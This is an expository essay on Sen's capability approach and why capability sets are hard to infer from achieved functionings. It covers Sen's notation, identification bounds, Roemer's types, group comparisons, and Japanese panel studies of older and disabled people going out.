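# Measuring capability sets from achieved functionings

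## Functionings, capability sets and what there is to measure

The capability approach is a way of assessing how well off people are by what they are able to do and be. The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen introduced it in a 1979 lecture and developed it over the following decade. He meant it as an alternative to the two measures of well-being that most economists used. One was the goods a person commands, usually summed up in her income. The other was utility, meaning her happiness or how far she gets what she wants. Researchers have since applied the approach to poverty, disability, gender inequality and national development. Its most influential application is the United Nations' Human Development Index, which combines income, life expectancy and education.

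Sen objected to income as a measure because the same goods do different things for different people. In *The Standard of Living*, Sen (1985) compared two poor men. The first has a higher income and eats more, but he is more undernourished because he has a faster metabolism and a parasitic disease. Sen thought this man clearly did not have the higher standard of living. Happiness also fails as a measure, because a person who has learned to expect very little may be content with a life full of hardship. Sen therefore proposed looking directly at how people live. He called the things a person does or is her functionings. Examples are being well nourished, working, being literate and going out in the evening. The functionings a person actually has are her achieved functionings.

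Achieved functionings don't show what else a person could have done. Suppose two people are equally undernourished, one because he has no money for food and the other, who is wealthy, because she is fasting for religious reasons. A nutritionist would find the same condition in both, yet few people would say they have the same claim on public help, since one could eat and the other could not. *Functionings and Capabilities* (Basu and López-Calva, 2002) gives the milder example of a man who stayed in Poland instead of going to Florida. To judge his situation, one would want to know whether he could have gone and preferred not to, lacked the money, or failed to get a visa. Basu and López-Calva argue that an observer needs to know at least the set of options each person was free to choose from, which is her capability set, and the option she ended up with.

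### Sen's notation

Sen put these ideas into symbols in his 1985 book *Commodities and Capabilities*. The version below follows the compact restatement by the economist Schokkaert in *The capabilities approach*, but omits the subscripts for individual persons.

The starting point is x, the list of commodities a person possesses. Commodities matter because of their properties, so a function c converts the list into characteristics, c(x). For example, rice provides calories, and a bicycle carries a rider faster than she could walk. These characteristics do not depend on who owns the commodities.

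What the owner gets out of them is another matter. The symbol f stands for one pattern of use that this particular person can make of the characteristics. She might eat all the rice herself, or she might serve half of it to guests. Applying f to the characteristics gives her achieved functionings, b:

b = f(c(x))

Here b is a list with one entry for each functioning, such as how well nourished she is or whether she has entertained her friends.

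So far the notation describes only the life she is living. To describe the lives open to her, Sen let both x and f vary. Call X the set of commodity bundles she could obtain (Sen's word for these is her entitlements), and call F the set of all the ways of using commodities that she could adopt. Her capability set, Q, is then

Q = { b : b = f(c(x)) for some x in X and some f in F }

Q is the set of all combinations of functionings she could achieve, given the bundles she could obtain and the uses she could make of them.

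In the fasting example, suppose that nourishment is the only functioning of interest, and write 1 for nourished and 0 for undernourished. Both people have b = 0, but Q = {0} for the poor person and Q = {0, 1} for the wealthy one. Their sets differ because of X, since only the wealthy person can buy food. A third person might have plenty of food but also a disease that stops her body from absorbing it. Her set is also {0}, but because of F rather than X.

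When there is more than one functioning, each member of Q is a combination of functionings. In *Wellbeing, Freedom and Social Justice*, Robeyns gives the example of a low-skilled single parent in a country with few social services. The parent could hold a job that feeds the family, or stay at home and give the children the care they need, but could not do both. If the first entry stands for the job and the second for the care, the parent's set contains (1, 0) and (0, 1) but not (1, 1). An interviewer who asked about the two functionings separately would receive two truthful answers of "yes, I could" and would miss the conflict between them, which is what makes the parent's life hard.

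A person's capability set can also depend on what other people do. Following Kaushik Basu, Robeyns counts an opportunity only if other people's choices leave it open. She gives the example of a family that can afford higher education for only one child. The youngest has that opportunity only if no older sibling has already used it. A researcher who assessed each child separately might count university as an opportunity for every one of them.

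The notation simplifies in other ways. A combination is either in Q or outside it, but many real opportunities are uncertain. Robeyns observes that an equally talented man and woman may both be able to succeed in a profession, with a lower chance for the woman because of biases against her. She suggests describing such opportunities as more or less robust. The notation also leaves out time. The development scholar Gasper (2006), in *What is the Capability Approach?*, notes that health and education, perhaps the most central cases, involve processes that take many years. Whether a woman of forty "could" be an engineer, for example, depends on whether we count from today or from her schooldays.

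### Conversion factors

Conversion factors are the circumstances that govern how far a person can turn resources into functionings. Researchers usually sort them into personal, social and environmental factors, which Robeyns illustrates with a bicycle. If a woman owns a bicycle but never learned to ride, her lack of skill is a personal factor that keeps it from doing much for her mobility. If she rides well but lives where social norms forbid women to cycle, the factor is social. If she lives where there are no decent roads, it is environmental. Her possessions, x, and their characteristics, c(x), are the same in all three cases, but she lacks the f that would turn the bicycle into a quick journey to work.

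Asking her how she feels about the bicycle would not help either. In a variant of the example in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sen's Capability Approach*, the owner has no legs but happens to find the bicycle delightful, even though it gives her no transport.

Conversion factors interact, and many of them can change. A person who cannot walk may be almost immobile in a town with broken pavements and high-stepped buses, but the same impairment restricts her far less if she has a wheelchair, the streets are level and the buses are adapted. This helps policymakers see where to intervene, but it complicates measuring Q, because we can infer little about where she can go from a record of the impairment alone or the wheelchair alone. Robeyns concludes that we can learn what people are able to do either by gathering full information on their resources and conversion factors or by examining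 their functionings and capabilities directly.

### Two tasks

"Measuring capability" can mean finding out which functionings, and which combinations of them, are in a person's set, or it can mean assessing how valuable that set is. Writers often conflate the two, partly because "capability" itself has two definitions. Gasper found that Sen generally used it to mean the set of attainable lives, while some of his leading followers, including Robeyns, used it to mean something closer to the value of the set, counting only opportunities that people have reason to want. Every new option therefore enlarges a person's capability on the first definition, but an option she has good reason to reject adds nothing on the second.

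Valuing a set is difficult even for someone who knows exactly what is in it. One case is easy: if one set contains everything in another and more besides, it offers at least as much freedom. Usually, though, each of two sets has something the other lacks. The simplest rule would be to count the options, and this is where a well-known theorem by Prasanta Pattanaik and Yongsheng Xu comes in. Schokkaert sets out its three conditions for ranking finite sets by the freedom they offer:

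- Any two sets with only one option each offer the same freedom.
- Having two distinct options is better than having just one of them.
- Adding the same new option to two sets never changes how they rank against each other.

Counting options is the only way to rank sets that satisfies all three conditions, though each condition looks harmless. {b} ties with {c} by the first condition, so {a, b} ties with {a, c} by the third. Repeating the step shows that all sets of two options tie, then all sets of three, and so on. The second condition, together with the third, puts larger sets above smaller ones.

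Sen replied that such a ranking ignores how good the options are. A tenth brand of washing powder would count for as much as the chance to vote. In another of his examples, reported by the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, ridding a region of malaria makes its inhabitants freer even though it does not give them more options, since they can no longer live in a malarial area. Any satisfactory valuation therefore has to include somebody's judgement of what is worth having, and economists have not agreed on whose judgement to use.

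Most of what follows concerns the first task, finding what is in the set. This is hard enough by itself, and it has to come first because nobody can value a set without knowing its contents. It still involves some value judgement, since a person's doings and beings can be described and subdivided without end, and Sen acknowledged that picking out the ones that matter is already an act of valuation. But that choice can be made separately. Robeyns argues for defining functionings neutrally, so that the word covers bad ones (being ill), disputed ones (sex work) and ones whose value depends on the circumstances, such as caring for a relative, which may be a joy for a few hours a week but a burden all day, every day. Once a researcher has settled on a list, whether going out in the evening belongs to a given person's set is a question of fact, even though she may never have done it.

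The meaning of "capability" has shifted. In Sen's early writings, a person's capability was her whole set, so each person had only one and the plural referred to several people. Robeyns explains that most later writers, including the philosopher Martha Nussbaum, call each separate opportunity a capability, so one person has many. Specialists in formal welfare economics kept the older sense, and Sen came to use both. Here, "capability set" always means the whole of Q, and "a capability" means one opportunity within it, that is, a functioning that appears in at least one of the combinations the person could have. Neither term means a skill, which is what "capability" suggests in ordinary speech. For example, a trained nurse who cannot get a licence has the skill to nurse but not the capability.

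### Where the evidence comes from

Researchers cannot measure the capability set Q directly. They have three kinds of evidence about it: people's resources and other proxy indicators, people's own statements, and observable functionings.

Measuring resources has the longest history. Sen traces it back to William Petty, who in about 1676 wanted to know the condition of the English king's subjects, including their safety and happiness, and estimated national income because he could count it. A century later the mathematician Joseph-Louis Lagrange came closer to the modern idea. He converted vegetable foods into equivalent amounts of wheat and all meat into beef, and he roughly allowed for conversion factors by specifying different requirements for groups such as soldiers and the inhabitants of Paris. Data on income and assets provide information about X, and data on disability, transport or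 local schools provide some information about F. To derive Q, a researcher still has to assume how X and F combine.

The obvious alternative is to ask people about what they did not do, with questions such as "Could you have gone, and if not, what stopped you?" But people may not know much about the options they had. Gasper quotes the philosopher Joshua Cohen on a science teacher who might have stuck with physics or tried to become an actor. In Cohen's view, even a candid teacher could not report his capability set, because he has no access to it himself, and there may be no definite answer to what would have happened. This is a strong objection to questions about whole careers, but a much weaker one to asking whether someone could afford an evening out next week. Cohen allowed that there is evidence about a limited range of alternatives. Even small questions face a different problem, because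 Sen warned that people may stop wanting what they have no hope of getting. Someone who answers "I don't want to" may have lost the desire because they can't.

Observed functionings are the most plentiful evidence, and applied researchers nearly always use them in place of capability, as Gasper notes. Schokkaert found that, after about two decades of empirical studies, almost none had a full model of how people's achievements arise from their opportunities, psychology and surroundings. Without such a model, we can infer very little about Q from an observed functioning. If a doctor finds that a woman is undernourished, then being undernourished was in her set, but the doctor cannot tell from the examination whether anything else was.

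## Why observed behaviour does not reveal the options behind it

The functionings a person achieves show only that this one combination was in her capability set. Any other combinations in the set are counterfactual, because they concern what would have happened if she had chosen differently. Leßmann (2012), in *Applying the Capability Approach Empirically*, counts this as one of the two main difficulties in applying the approach, along with deciding which functionings to include.

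Suppose that going out is the only functioning of interest, with 1 for going out and 0 for staying in. A person's capability set could be {0}, {1} or {0, 1}. Seeing her stay in rules out {1}, and seeing her go out rules out {0}, but neither observation can rule out or confirm {0, 1}. Even someone who goes out every evening may have no alternative, perhaps because she works nights. This matters because, as Leßmann notes, Sen thought that losing options could lower a person's standard of living even when the option she chose was still open.

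The number of capability sets consistent with an observed combination of functionings grows quickly with the number of functionings. Two yes-or-no functionings give four combinations, and eight possible sets contain the observed one. Three functionings give eight combinations, and 128 possible sets contain the observed one.

### What a survey can tell us about a population

One might hope that data on many people would reveal what data on one person cannot. To see why they don't, suppose that everyone is free to stay in, and define three shares:

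- r is the share of people who are able to go out.
- p is the share of those able people who choose to go out.
- q is the share of all people who go out.

Then

q = r × p

This holds by definition, because p counts only people who are able to go. An interviewer who asks people whether they went out learns only q. The table shows three of the many situations that would give a q of 0.4 in a town of 100 people.

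| Share able to go (r) | Share of those who choose to (p) | Went out | Stayed in by choice | Could not go |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1 | 40 | 0 | 60 |
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| 1 | 0.4 | 40 | 60 | 0 |

A council considering a subsidy for evening buses would want to know whether it faced the first situation, where 60 people are stuck at home and better transport might help them, or the last, where everyone at home is there by choice.

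The observed rate q equals p times r, where r is the share of people who are able to achieve the functioning and p is the share of those people who do. Since p cannot be more than 1, r must lie between q and 1. Every value in that range is possible, because p = q/r would produce the observed rate. Without further assumptions, then, r could be anywhere from 0.4 to 1, and the observed rate is a lower bound on the share of people who are able.

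This bound is more useful for some functionings than for others. If 97% of a population is well nourished, the share who could be is between 97% and 100%. If 2% of people play the violin, the share who could have learned is between 2% and 100%. Achieved functionings are therefore a reasonable guide to capability for things that nearly everyone does, but a poor one for things that depend on taste.

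A larger sample makes the estimate of q more precise but does not narrow the range of possible values for r. If 40 out of 100 respondents went out, the margin of error for q is about ten percentage points either way. With 10,000 respondents it shrinks to about one point. But even if we interviewed everyone in the country and found that q was exactly 0.4, r could still be anything from 0.4 to 1. Economists call this an identification problem, meaning that the data and stated assumptions together do not determine the value of an unknown quantity. Narrowing the range requires other information or a further assumption, for example that two groups are equally keen on going out but differ in how many of their members are able to.

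Researchers who use achieved functionings as a stand-in for capability in effect assume that everyone who can do something does it. This can lead them to rank groups by capability in the wrong order. Suppose that 80% of one group can go out and half of those choose to, while 50% of another group can go out and all of them do. The second group goes out at a higher rate (50% against 40%), even though a smaller share of its members have the option.

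### Why revealed preference does not help

Economists usually learn from people's choices through revealed preference, a method Paul Samuelson introduced in 1938. If a shopper buys one basket of goods when she could have afforded another, the economist infers that she prefers the one she bought. Prices and her income show which baskets she could have afforded, so the economist takes her options as known and infers her preferences.

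To measure capability, we have to infer a person's option set. If a man stays in on Friday and we know he could have gone out, we can infer that he preferred to stay in. If we know instead that he wanted to go out, we can infer that something stopped him. If we know neither his options nor his preferences, we can't infer either from his staying in. Knowing his budget isn't enough to identify his options, because conversion factors also affect what he can do. For example, a wheelchair user may have the money for a theatre ticket but be unable to get up the theatre's steps.

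A researcher might try to get around this by assuming that everyone picks whatever is best for them, and that an evening out is better for most people than an evening at home. But as Clark (2005) explains in *Sen's Capability Approach and the Many Spaces of Human Well-being*, Sen called the choice-based account of well-being a "non-starter" because people do not always choose in their own interest and often take account of wider concerns. Sen was objecting to the use of choices to measure how well off people are, but his reason also applies to inferring people's options from their choices. If a woman gives up an evening out she would have enjoyed to sit with a sick neighbour, a researcher who assumed self-interest would wrongly conclude that she couldn't go out.

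Watching the same person for longer helps a little. If she goes out once in a year, she was able to go out on at least that day. If her circumstances stay the same, everything she does during the year belongs to her capability set, but that assumption becomes less plausible as the period gets longer. And if she never goes out, we still can't tell whether she could have.

### Unknown, joint and interdependent options

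In practice, it is often unclear what "able" means. Dagsvik (2012), in *Making Sen's capability approach operational*, notes that a capability set could mean either the options objectively available to a person or those effectively available, meaning that she can make full use of them. Suppose a town runs a free evening bus to the centre, but half the residents have never heard of it and have no other way of getting there. On the objective reading, everyone can go out and r is 1, while on the effective reading only half can, so r is 0.5. If 40% of residents go out, both readings fit the data, with p at 0.4 and 0.8 respectively.

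Sen emphasised people's "actual ability to achieve". Schokkaert takes this to mean that limits on a person's capacity to make decisions, including those caused by her social background, should count when we define or evaluate her capability set. A researcher who follows Sen therefore needs evidence about both the buses and what residents know and can act on.

Another difficulty is that people may be able to do two things separately but not together. The single parent described earlier could take a job or care for the children but not both. Even if we knew that all 100 single parents in a group could take a job and that all 100 could provide the care, the share who could do both might be anything from zero to 100%. Seeing some parents do both would raise the lower limit, but if none do, we can't tell whether this is because they can't or because they don't want to.

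Dagsvik treats each whole combination of functionings as a single option. In his example, a household chooses among combinations of home, school and job, and its capability set contains only the combinations open to it. This is the right definition, but it produces many options. Five types of home, four types of school and ten types of job give 200 combinations, and we observe only the one each household chooses.

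A harder problem arises when one person's options depend on other people's choices, as in the family that could afford university for only one child. Basu raised it in his 1987 review of Sen's *Commodities and Capabilities*. Schokkaert illustrates it with the standard textbook diagram of two people trading two goods. To add numbers, suppose Anna has eight loaves of bread and two bottles of wine, Ben has two loaves and eight bottles, and they trade one loaf for one bottle until each has five of both. At this price, Anna's budget would also cover three loaves and seven bottles, but she can't have seven of the ten bottles while Ben keeps five. About half of the bundles in her budget are open to her only if Ben chooses differently.

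Two traders are a special case, as Schokkaert acknowledges. In a market with many buyers, no single person's choice has much effect on prices, so it is more reasonable to say that each can choose freely within her budget. But Basu's problem arises wherever places are limited. If the only thing to do one evening in a town of 100 residents is attend a concert, and residents fill all 40 seats in the hall, the number who were able to go depends on how we treat other people's choices. If we hold everyone else's choices fixed, as Robeyns does when she counts only opportunities that others leave open, the answer is 40, even if the other 60 had no wish to go. If we count everyone who could have had a seat had the others chosen differently, the answer is 100. Both answers describe the same evening, so we cannot choose between them by collecting more data and have to decide what we mean by an option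 before we can measure it.

Basu's problem is that when several people choose at once, it is unclear what any one person's capability set is. This differs from some sociologists' complaint that the capability approach neglects society. Schokkaert thinks that complaint largely rests on a misunderstanding, because the approach has always treated people's opportunities as depending on their social surroundings.

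### Can capability sets be measured at all?

Some economists have doubted whether the approach is workable. Sugden, in *Welfare, Resources, and Capabilities*, a 1993 review of Sen's *Inequality Reexamined*, asked how far Sen's framework could be put into practice. He pointed to the large number of functionings Sen considered relevant, the disagreement among reasonable people about what a good life is, and the unsolved problem of how to value sets. These doubts mostly concern what to count and how to value it, and a researcher could settle all of them and still not know which options a particular person has.

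To infer the options a person did not take, researchers need a model of how likely someone with a given capability set is to end up with a given achievement. Silva-Leander (2011), in *On the Possibility of Measuring Freedom*, objects that such models rely on people behaving in constant and predictable ways, an assumption Sen had criticised in mainstream economics. In Sen's view, rational people can set their own goals and can act against their own interests out of commitment to something else. For example, nobody could predict that a man would fast from the amount of food in his house. If Sen is right, these models don't work for measuring capability sets.

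Silva-Leander adds an argument from Sugden's later work. People sometimes act originally, by finding a new kind of meaningful action. An observer cannot list these actions in advance, because nobody has yet seen the meaning in them. A person's set of options is therefore always open-ended to an observer.

The argument from originality shows that we can't list everything a person could do, but it is much weaker once a researcher has chosen a short list of functionings. To find out whether someone could go out on Friday, we don't need to know every original thing she might do while she was out.

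The argument about consistency is more serious, but people do not have to be as predictable as it implies. The equation q = r × p requires only that some share of the people who can go out do so. That share can be stable even when individuals are erratic, just as an insurer can estimate how many drivers will have accidents without knowing which ones.

Dagsvik develops this reply using random choice models, which go back to the psychologist Louis Thurstone's work in the 1920s. Thurstone wanted to explain why people sometimes choose differently when they repeatedly face what looks like the same choice. In these models, the appeal of each option has a stable part and a random part. The person picks whichever option appeals most at that moment, and the model gives only the probability of each choice.

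Probabilistic choice allows behaviour that standard theory rules out. Suppose that the cinema has a stable appeal of 3, a café 2 and staying at home 1, and that a person choosing between any two picks each with a probability proportional to its appeal. She then picks the cinema over the café with probability 3/5, the café over home with probability 2/3, and home over the cinema with probability 1/4. Together these choices form a cycle, which a strictly consistent person would never produce. If her choices are independent, she makes all three with probability 1/10, and the opposite cycle is equally likely.

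Dagsvik also finds Sen's hostility to choice theory surprising. Any assessment of welfare has to rank functionings, and a panel of experts would probably disagree about the ranking too, so replacing people's own choices with expert judgement doesn't get rid of inconsistency.

I think his reply refutes the claim that measurement requires strictly consistent people, but random choice models still require the probabilities to follow a regular pattern that the researcher can specify. Randomness also doesn't separate ability from preference. In Dagsvik's version for options that the researcher cannot see, the number of options of each type and their typical appeal affect the choice probabilities only as a product. The researcher therefore can't separate the two without other evidence about one of them, which is the same difficulty as with r and p.

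Drawing on Immanuel Kant, Silva-Leander proposes measuring autonomy instead of opportunities. People exercise autonomy when they intentionally achieve aims that are worth having. In the *Odyssey*, Ulysses orders his crew to tie him to the mast so that he cannot follow the Sirens' song. He has fewer options afterwards, but on this view he has used his freedom well. Measuring autonomy would require knowing what people intended, which we can't observe either. Silva-Leander accepts that this may be an insurmountable problem for comparing individuals, and he turns to laws and other collective decisions, which people make in public.

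Sen's more modest alternative was to describe functionings more finely. A refined functioning is a functioning described together with the alternatives the person had, so fasting (not eating when one could eat) is a different functioning from starving. Basu and López-Calva add that being able to choose is an unusual functioning, because it depends on the other functionings available and people typically cannot choose how much of it to have.

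Schokkaert considers refined functionings more promising for empirical work than full capability sets, because researchers don't have to describe every option a person had. But they still can't rely on her behaviour alone. Before recording that someone is fasting, they have to find out whether she could have eaten. They can look for clues in her surroundings, such as whether she had money and whether the shops had food.

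## Comparing people in similar circumstances

Another clue is what other people in the same position do. If two women live on the same street, have the same pension and walk equally well, and one of them goes to a choir every Thursday, the other could probably go too, even if she never has. What a woman has done in the past is similar evidence, as long as her circumstances haven't changed.

Gotoh (2018), in *Applying the Capability Approach to Develop Multidimensional Indexes for Individual Opportunity Sets*, estimated capability sets by taking people who had the same resources and the same ability to use them, but who valued things differently, and pooling what each had chosen to achieve. Suppose one such woman spends Thursday evening at the choir, another at a friend's house and a third at home. The researcher then includes all three evenings in each woman's capability set.

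A pooled set is too large if the women differ in some way the researcher didn't record, for example if the singer has a daughter who drives her. It can also be too small, for example if the women could have gone to see a film but none of them wanted to. The method therefore works best with people who have similar options but different preferences.

### Gaps between groups

Researchers can rarely match individuals this closely, so they often compare large groups such as men and women. Robeyns (2003) argued in *Sen's Capability Approach and Gender Inequality* that we can take inequalities in achieved functionings between groups to reflect inequalities in capability. In her later book, she says this inference fails if there is a plausible reason why the two groups would systematically choose differently. One man may stay in because he dislikes crowds, but every large group includes people like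 him, so his dislike can't explain a persistent gap between groups.

The political theorist Anne Phillips made a related argument in *Defending equality of outcome* (2004). According to the summary in Stanford University's literature guide *Equality of Outcome*, she held that anyone who takes equality of opportunity seriously for race, gender and political representation should expect equal outcomes. On this view, if women hold far fewer seats in a parliament than men, we should suspect that they had less chance of getting one.

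To see how much this argument can establish, suppose that 50% of group A and 30% of group B go out in the evening. As before, the share who go out is q = r × p, where r is the share who are able to and p is the share of those able people who choose to. If p is the same in both groups, it cancels when we divide one group's rate by the other's:

r(B) / r(A) = q(B) / q(A) = 0.3 / 0.5 = 0.6

So the share of B's members who are able to go out is 0.6 times A's share. The shares themselves are unknown, because p could be anything from 0.5 to 1.

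| Share of able people who go out, in both groups (p) | Able to go out in A | Able to go out in B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 30% | 20 points |
| 0.75 | 67% | 40% | 27 points |
| 0.5 | 100% | 60% | 40 points |

The share of people who can go out is between 0.5 and 1 in A and between 0.3 and 0.6 in B. Without the assumption, B's share could have been anywhere from 0.3 to 1 and might have exceeded A's. We now know that B is more restricted and that at least 40% of its members can't go out, but we can't tell from the comparison whether anyone in A is unable to.

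The ranking also holds if tastes differ somewhat. B has a smaller share of able people than A as long as its able members choose to go out more than 0.6 times as often as A's. If 80% of the able people in A go out, for example, B has the smaller share unless 48% or fewer of its able people do. A critic therefore has to show that tastes differ by at least that much.

Equal tastes do not guarantee equal values of p, however, because what people choose also depends on their other options. *Capabilities and Gender*, Pomona College's course notes on Robeyns's article, gives an example. Suppose women who take less demanding careers can have rich social lives, perhaps through a parent-teacher association, but men are not welcome in those circles. Women might then choose demanding careers less often than men, even if both sexes have the same tastes and the same access to those careers. The inequality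 of capability here is in social life, and men have the smaller set. A researcher who looked only at careers would wrongly conclude that women were the restricted group.

The inference is much safer for some functionings than for others. Rod Hick and Tania Burchardt, whom Robeyns quotes, distinguish three situations. Almost nobody wants to be assaulted, so we can attribute differences in assault rates to differences in capability. In other cases preferences may play a part, but a government may reasonably proceed as if they didn't. In the remaining cases we need more evidence. I would put going out in the evening in the last group, since plenty of people who could go out prefer not to.

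Group comparisons also leave out inequality within groups. Two groups could have the same average even if some members of each had almost no options. In *Inequality and the Capability Approach*, Burchardt and Hick (2017) distinguish "horizontal" inequality, between subgroups of a population, from "vertical" inequality, between the top and the bottom. They find that the capability literature covers horizontal inequality extensively but contains little about vertical inequality.

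### Roemer's types

The economist John Roemer developed a more systematic way of comparing similar people. *Equality of opportunity* (Roemer and Trannoy, 2014) places it in a line of egalitarian thought that seeks to equalise opportunities instead of outcomes, because people bear some responsibility for how their lives turn out. Roemer sorts people into types, each consisting of everyone who shares the same circumstances, meaning factors beyond their control such as their sex or their parents' education. Economists call the remaining factors "effort", although the term covers everything for which we hold people responsible, including their choices.

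Ackermans (2022) explains in *Causal bias in measures of inequality of opportunity* that researchers typically assume people who share the same circumstances have the same opportunity set, which consists of the efforts they could make and the outcome that would follow from each. On this assumption, the spread of outcomes within the group shows what was possible for each member. For example, if the daughters of farm labourers in some region earn between 10,000 and 40,000 a year, a researcher would treat that range as open to each of them.

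Most studies then summarise each type by its average outcome and measure inequality of opportunity by the differences between these averages. This ignores how outcomes are spread within each type. A type whose members all earn 25,000 has the same average as one whose members are evenly spread between 10,000 and 40,000. The second type has more options if the spread comes from choice, but only more risk if it comes from luck.

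The result depends heavily on which circumstances define the types. Suppose 40 of a town's 100 residents went out. If we treat all the residents as one type, we observe both going out and staying in, so we conclude that all 100 could have done either. Now suppose half the residents live on a bus route, and all 40 who went out are from that half. If we split the town into two types by whether people live on the route, we conclude that only the 50 who do could have gone out. We could keep adding circumstances, such as health, income and family, until each type contained one person. Each person's estimated set would then contain only what she did, and the estimated share able to go out would be 40%.

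The same data have therefore given us 100%, 50% and 40%, which span the full range that q = r × p allowed. With broad types, we count too many differences in ability as differences in taste, while with very narrow types we count all differences in taste as differences in ability. Chance makes this worse when types are small. If all ten people in a type could go out but each had only a 10% chance of doing so on a given evening, nobody would go out about 35% of the time.

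The choice of types should also depend on what we are measuring. Roemer distinguishes between what people are and are not responsible for, but a capability set depends on what they can do, whoever is to blame. A man who breaks his leg skiing recklessly may be responsible for the injury, but he still can't walk to the cinema. To estimate his options, we should compare him with other people with broken legs. A difference that only affects what people want, such as a love of films, should not define a type, even if they got it from their parents.

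If a survey omits some relevant circumstances, the differences they cause appear as effort. Many economists have therefore treated this method's estimate as a lower bound on the true inequality of opportunity. Ackermans argues that the estimate can also be too high, because the method picks up correlations between circumstances and outcomes whether or not the circumstances cause the outcomes.

In one of Ackermans's examples, members of two religious groups apply to a college. The admissions committee doesn't know who belongs to which group, and membership has no effect on the quality of anyone's application. But upbringing affects both which group people join and how much they value academic work, so one group gets more places. A comparison of averages would show unequal opportunity even though, by assumption, there is none. I find this example less decisive than it looks, because it depends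 on not counting upbringing as a circumstance, and many researchers would count it. If it counts, someone comparing averages would be right that opportunities were unequal but would wrongly attribute this to group membership.

Another example does not depend on that judgement. Suppose wages in two occupations depend only on hours worked, and an accident kills everyone in one occupation who worked long hours. Average wages now differ between the occupations, although the survivors have the same opportunities as before. Surveys of older people living at home have a similar problem. If frail people move into care homes when they can no longer go out, the survey will make their age group seem more able than it is.

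Ackermans sets out the method that François Bourguignon, Francisco Ferreira and Marta Menéndez used for wages, which shows where these errors enter. They fit the equation

ln(w) = ψC + ε

where w is a person's wage, C lists her recorded circumstances, ψ holds the estimated effect of each circumstance, and ε is whatever the circumstances leave unexplained. They then replace everyone's C with the population average, keep each person's ε, and calculate the wages that result. Inequality of opportunity is the inequality in actual wages minus the inequality in these hypothetical ones. For this to work, ψ has to capture what would happen if circumstances changed, and ε has to reflect effort. In practice ε also contains luck and any circumstances that the survey missed.

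Roemer and Trannoy argued in 2015 that researchers who only want to measure the degree of inequality can learn something from correlations with past circumstances. Ackermans objects that Roemer and Trannoy define inequality of opportunity as inequality "due to" circumstances, which is a claim about causes. For capability sets, I think Ackermans is right. If we infer that a woman could have gone out because women like her do, we are making a claim about what would have happened if she had tried.

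### Disabled and non-disabled people

These comparisons are well suited to studying disability, because an impairment is a conversion factor. Dubois and Trani (2009), in *Extending the capability paradigm to address the complexity of disability*, discuss a 2005 national survey of randomly sampled households in Afghanistan. The analysis compared disabled with non-disabled people to estimate what disabled people would have achieved without their impairments. Dubois and Trani consider achieved functionings easy to measure this way but capabilities much harder, since a researcher has to identify people's potential choices in surroundings that keep changing.

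The assumption of equal tastes is often more plausible for disabled and non-disabled people than for men and women. People who lose a leg in an accident still want to see their friends. But disabled people are older on average in most populations, and older people may go out less for reasons unrelated to impairment, so a fair comparison would match people by age as well as income and place.

A series of Japanese studies has compared disabled people, people who receive care or support, and older people in general. Kambayashi, Gotoh and Kobayashi (2020), in *An Application of Capability Approach to Data about Going-Out/Staying-Home Activities*, began with a survey about going out and staying at home. They proposed four functionings that either activity might provide: safety, utility, self-respect and "ludus" (Latin for play). They also used what people did and the difficulties they encountered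 to measure how well these people could make use of things such as their surroundings and relationships.

In a follow-up study, *An Application of Capability Approach to Data about Going-Out/Staying-Home Activities (2)*, Kambayashi, Gotoh and colleagues (2022) used repeated surveys in a suburban municipality. By their measure, disabled people and care users had suffered more damage to their capability than residents over 65 in general. Some of the damage may have come from losing the ability to use resources, in which case giving them more money might not restore their options.

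Gotoh and Kambayashi (2023), in *What the Welfare State Left Behind*, looked at movement inside the home as well as outside it, and again found significant restrictions among disabled people and care users. They found that their reference group, older people in general, was also in a precarious situation. If, for example, only 70% of the reference group can go out, and disabled people are 0.6 times as likely to be able to, then 42% of disabled people can go out. A researcher who assumed that everyone in the reference group could go out would overestimate this figure at 60%.

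### Comparing a person with herself

Differences between people are less of a problem if we compare each person with herself at other times. Gotoh and Kambayashi (2026), in *Empirical Challenges in the Capability Approach*, do this with a panel survey that returns to the same older people in Japan. Kambayashi described a panel of this kind, with ten waves over three years, in a conference paper. In the 2026 study, Gotoh and Kambayashi aim to estimate the welfare people would get from the activity they did not choose, whether going out or staying at home.

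The study uses a fixed-effects model, which in its simplest form is

y = a + βd + e

Here y is a person's welfare in a given wave, and d is 1 if she went out and 0 if she stayed at home. The fixed effect, a, has a separate value for each person and absorbs everything about her that stays the same throughout the survey, such as a cheerful temperament. The term e covers everything else that varies from wave to wave, and β is the average difference that going out makes to welfare.

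Suppose that Yuki's welfare is 4 when she stays at home and 6 when she goes out, while Ken's is 7 and 8. If we met Yuki only at home and Ken only when he was out, we would see a difference of 4 and might credit all of it to going out. The fixed-effects model instead compares each person's welfare when out with their own welfare at home. The differences are 2 for Yuki and 1 for Ken, so if each of them stays at home and goes out equally often, the estimate of β is 1.5.

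Economists call an effect like β an average treatment effect, by analogy with medical trials. Gotoh and Kambayashi interpret it as the difference in welfare between two actions a person might take, and they call this gap "unfreedom". The name makes sense because someone who is miserable at home depends on being able to go out, whereas someone who is equally well off at home or out can do either without loss. Kambayashi makes a related distinction between the size of a person's capability and its shape, meaning how little it depends on what she does. If one person would have a welfare of 5 either way and another would have 2 at home and 8 outside, their average welfare is the same but the second person's capability is more lopsided.

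To compare groups, Gotoh and Kambayashi then combine individuals' results using several rules. These range from a utilitarian rule, which considers total or average welfare, to a Rawlsian rule, which gives priority to the worst off. Their main empirical finding is that the ranking of social groups varies significantly with the rule. For example, if the capability scores in one group are 9, 9 and 3, and those in another are all 6, the first group ranks higher under the utilitarian rule because its average is higher, but lower under the Rawlsian rule because its worst-off member scores only 3.

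The choice of weights can have a similar effect, and Kambayashi considers both equal weights and weights based on population shares. Suppose we score a group by averaging the welfare its members would get from each of the two actions. In the first group, welfare is 4 at home and 8 out, and a quarter of the members go out. In the second, welfare is 5 at home and 6 out, and three quarters go out. With equal weights, the first group scores higher, by 6 to 5.5. If we weight each action by the share of people who take it, the second scores higher, by 5.75 to 5. But weighting by shares gives us the average welfare people actually achieved, so it removes the unchosen option that the exercise was meant to include.

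I don't think an average effect can describe one person's capability set without strong further assumptions. If half the people in a panel gain 4 from going out and the other half lose 2, the average gain is 1, but nobody gains 1. We could estimate the gap in welfare between going out and staying at home separately for each person, but ten waves provide little data for this. Suppose a woman goes out in five waves and stays at home in five, and her welfare varies between waves with a standard deviation of 2. The margin of error on her gap would be about plus or minus 2.5 points, so we couldn't distinguish a true gap of 1.5 from zero.

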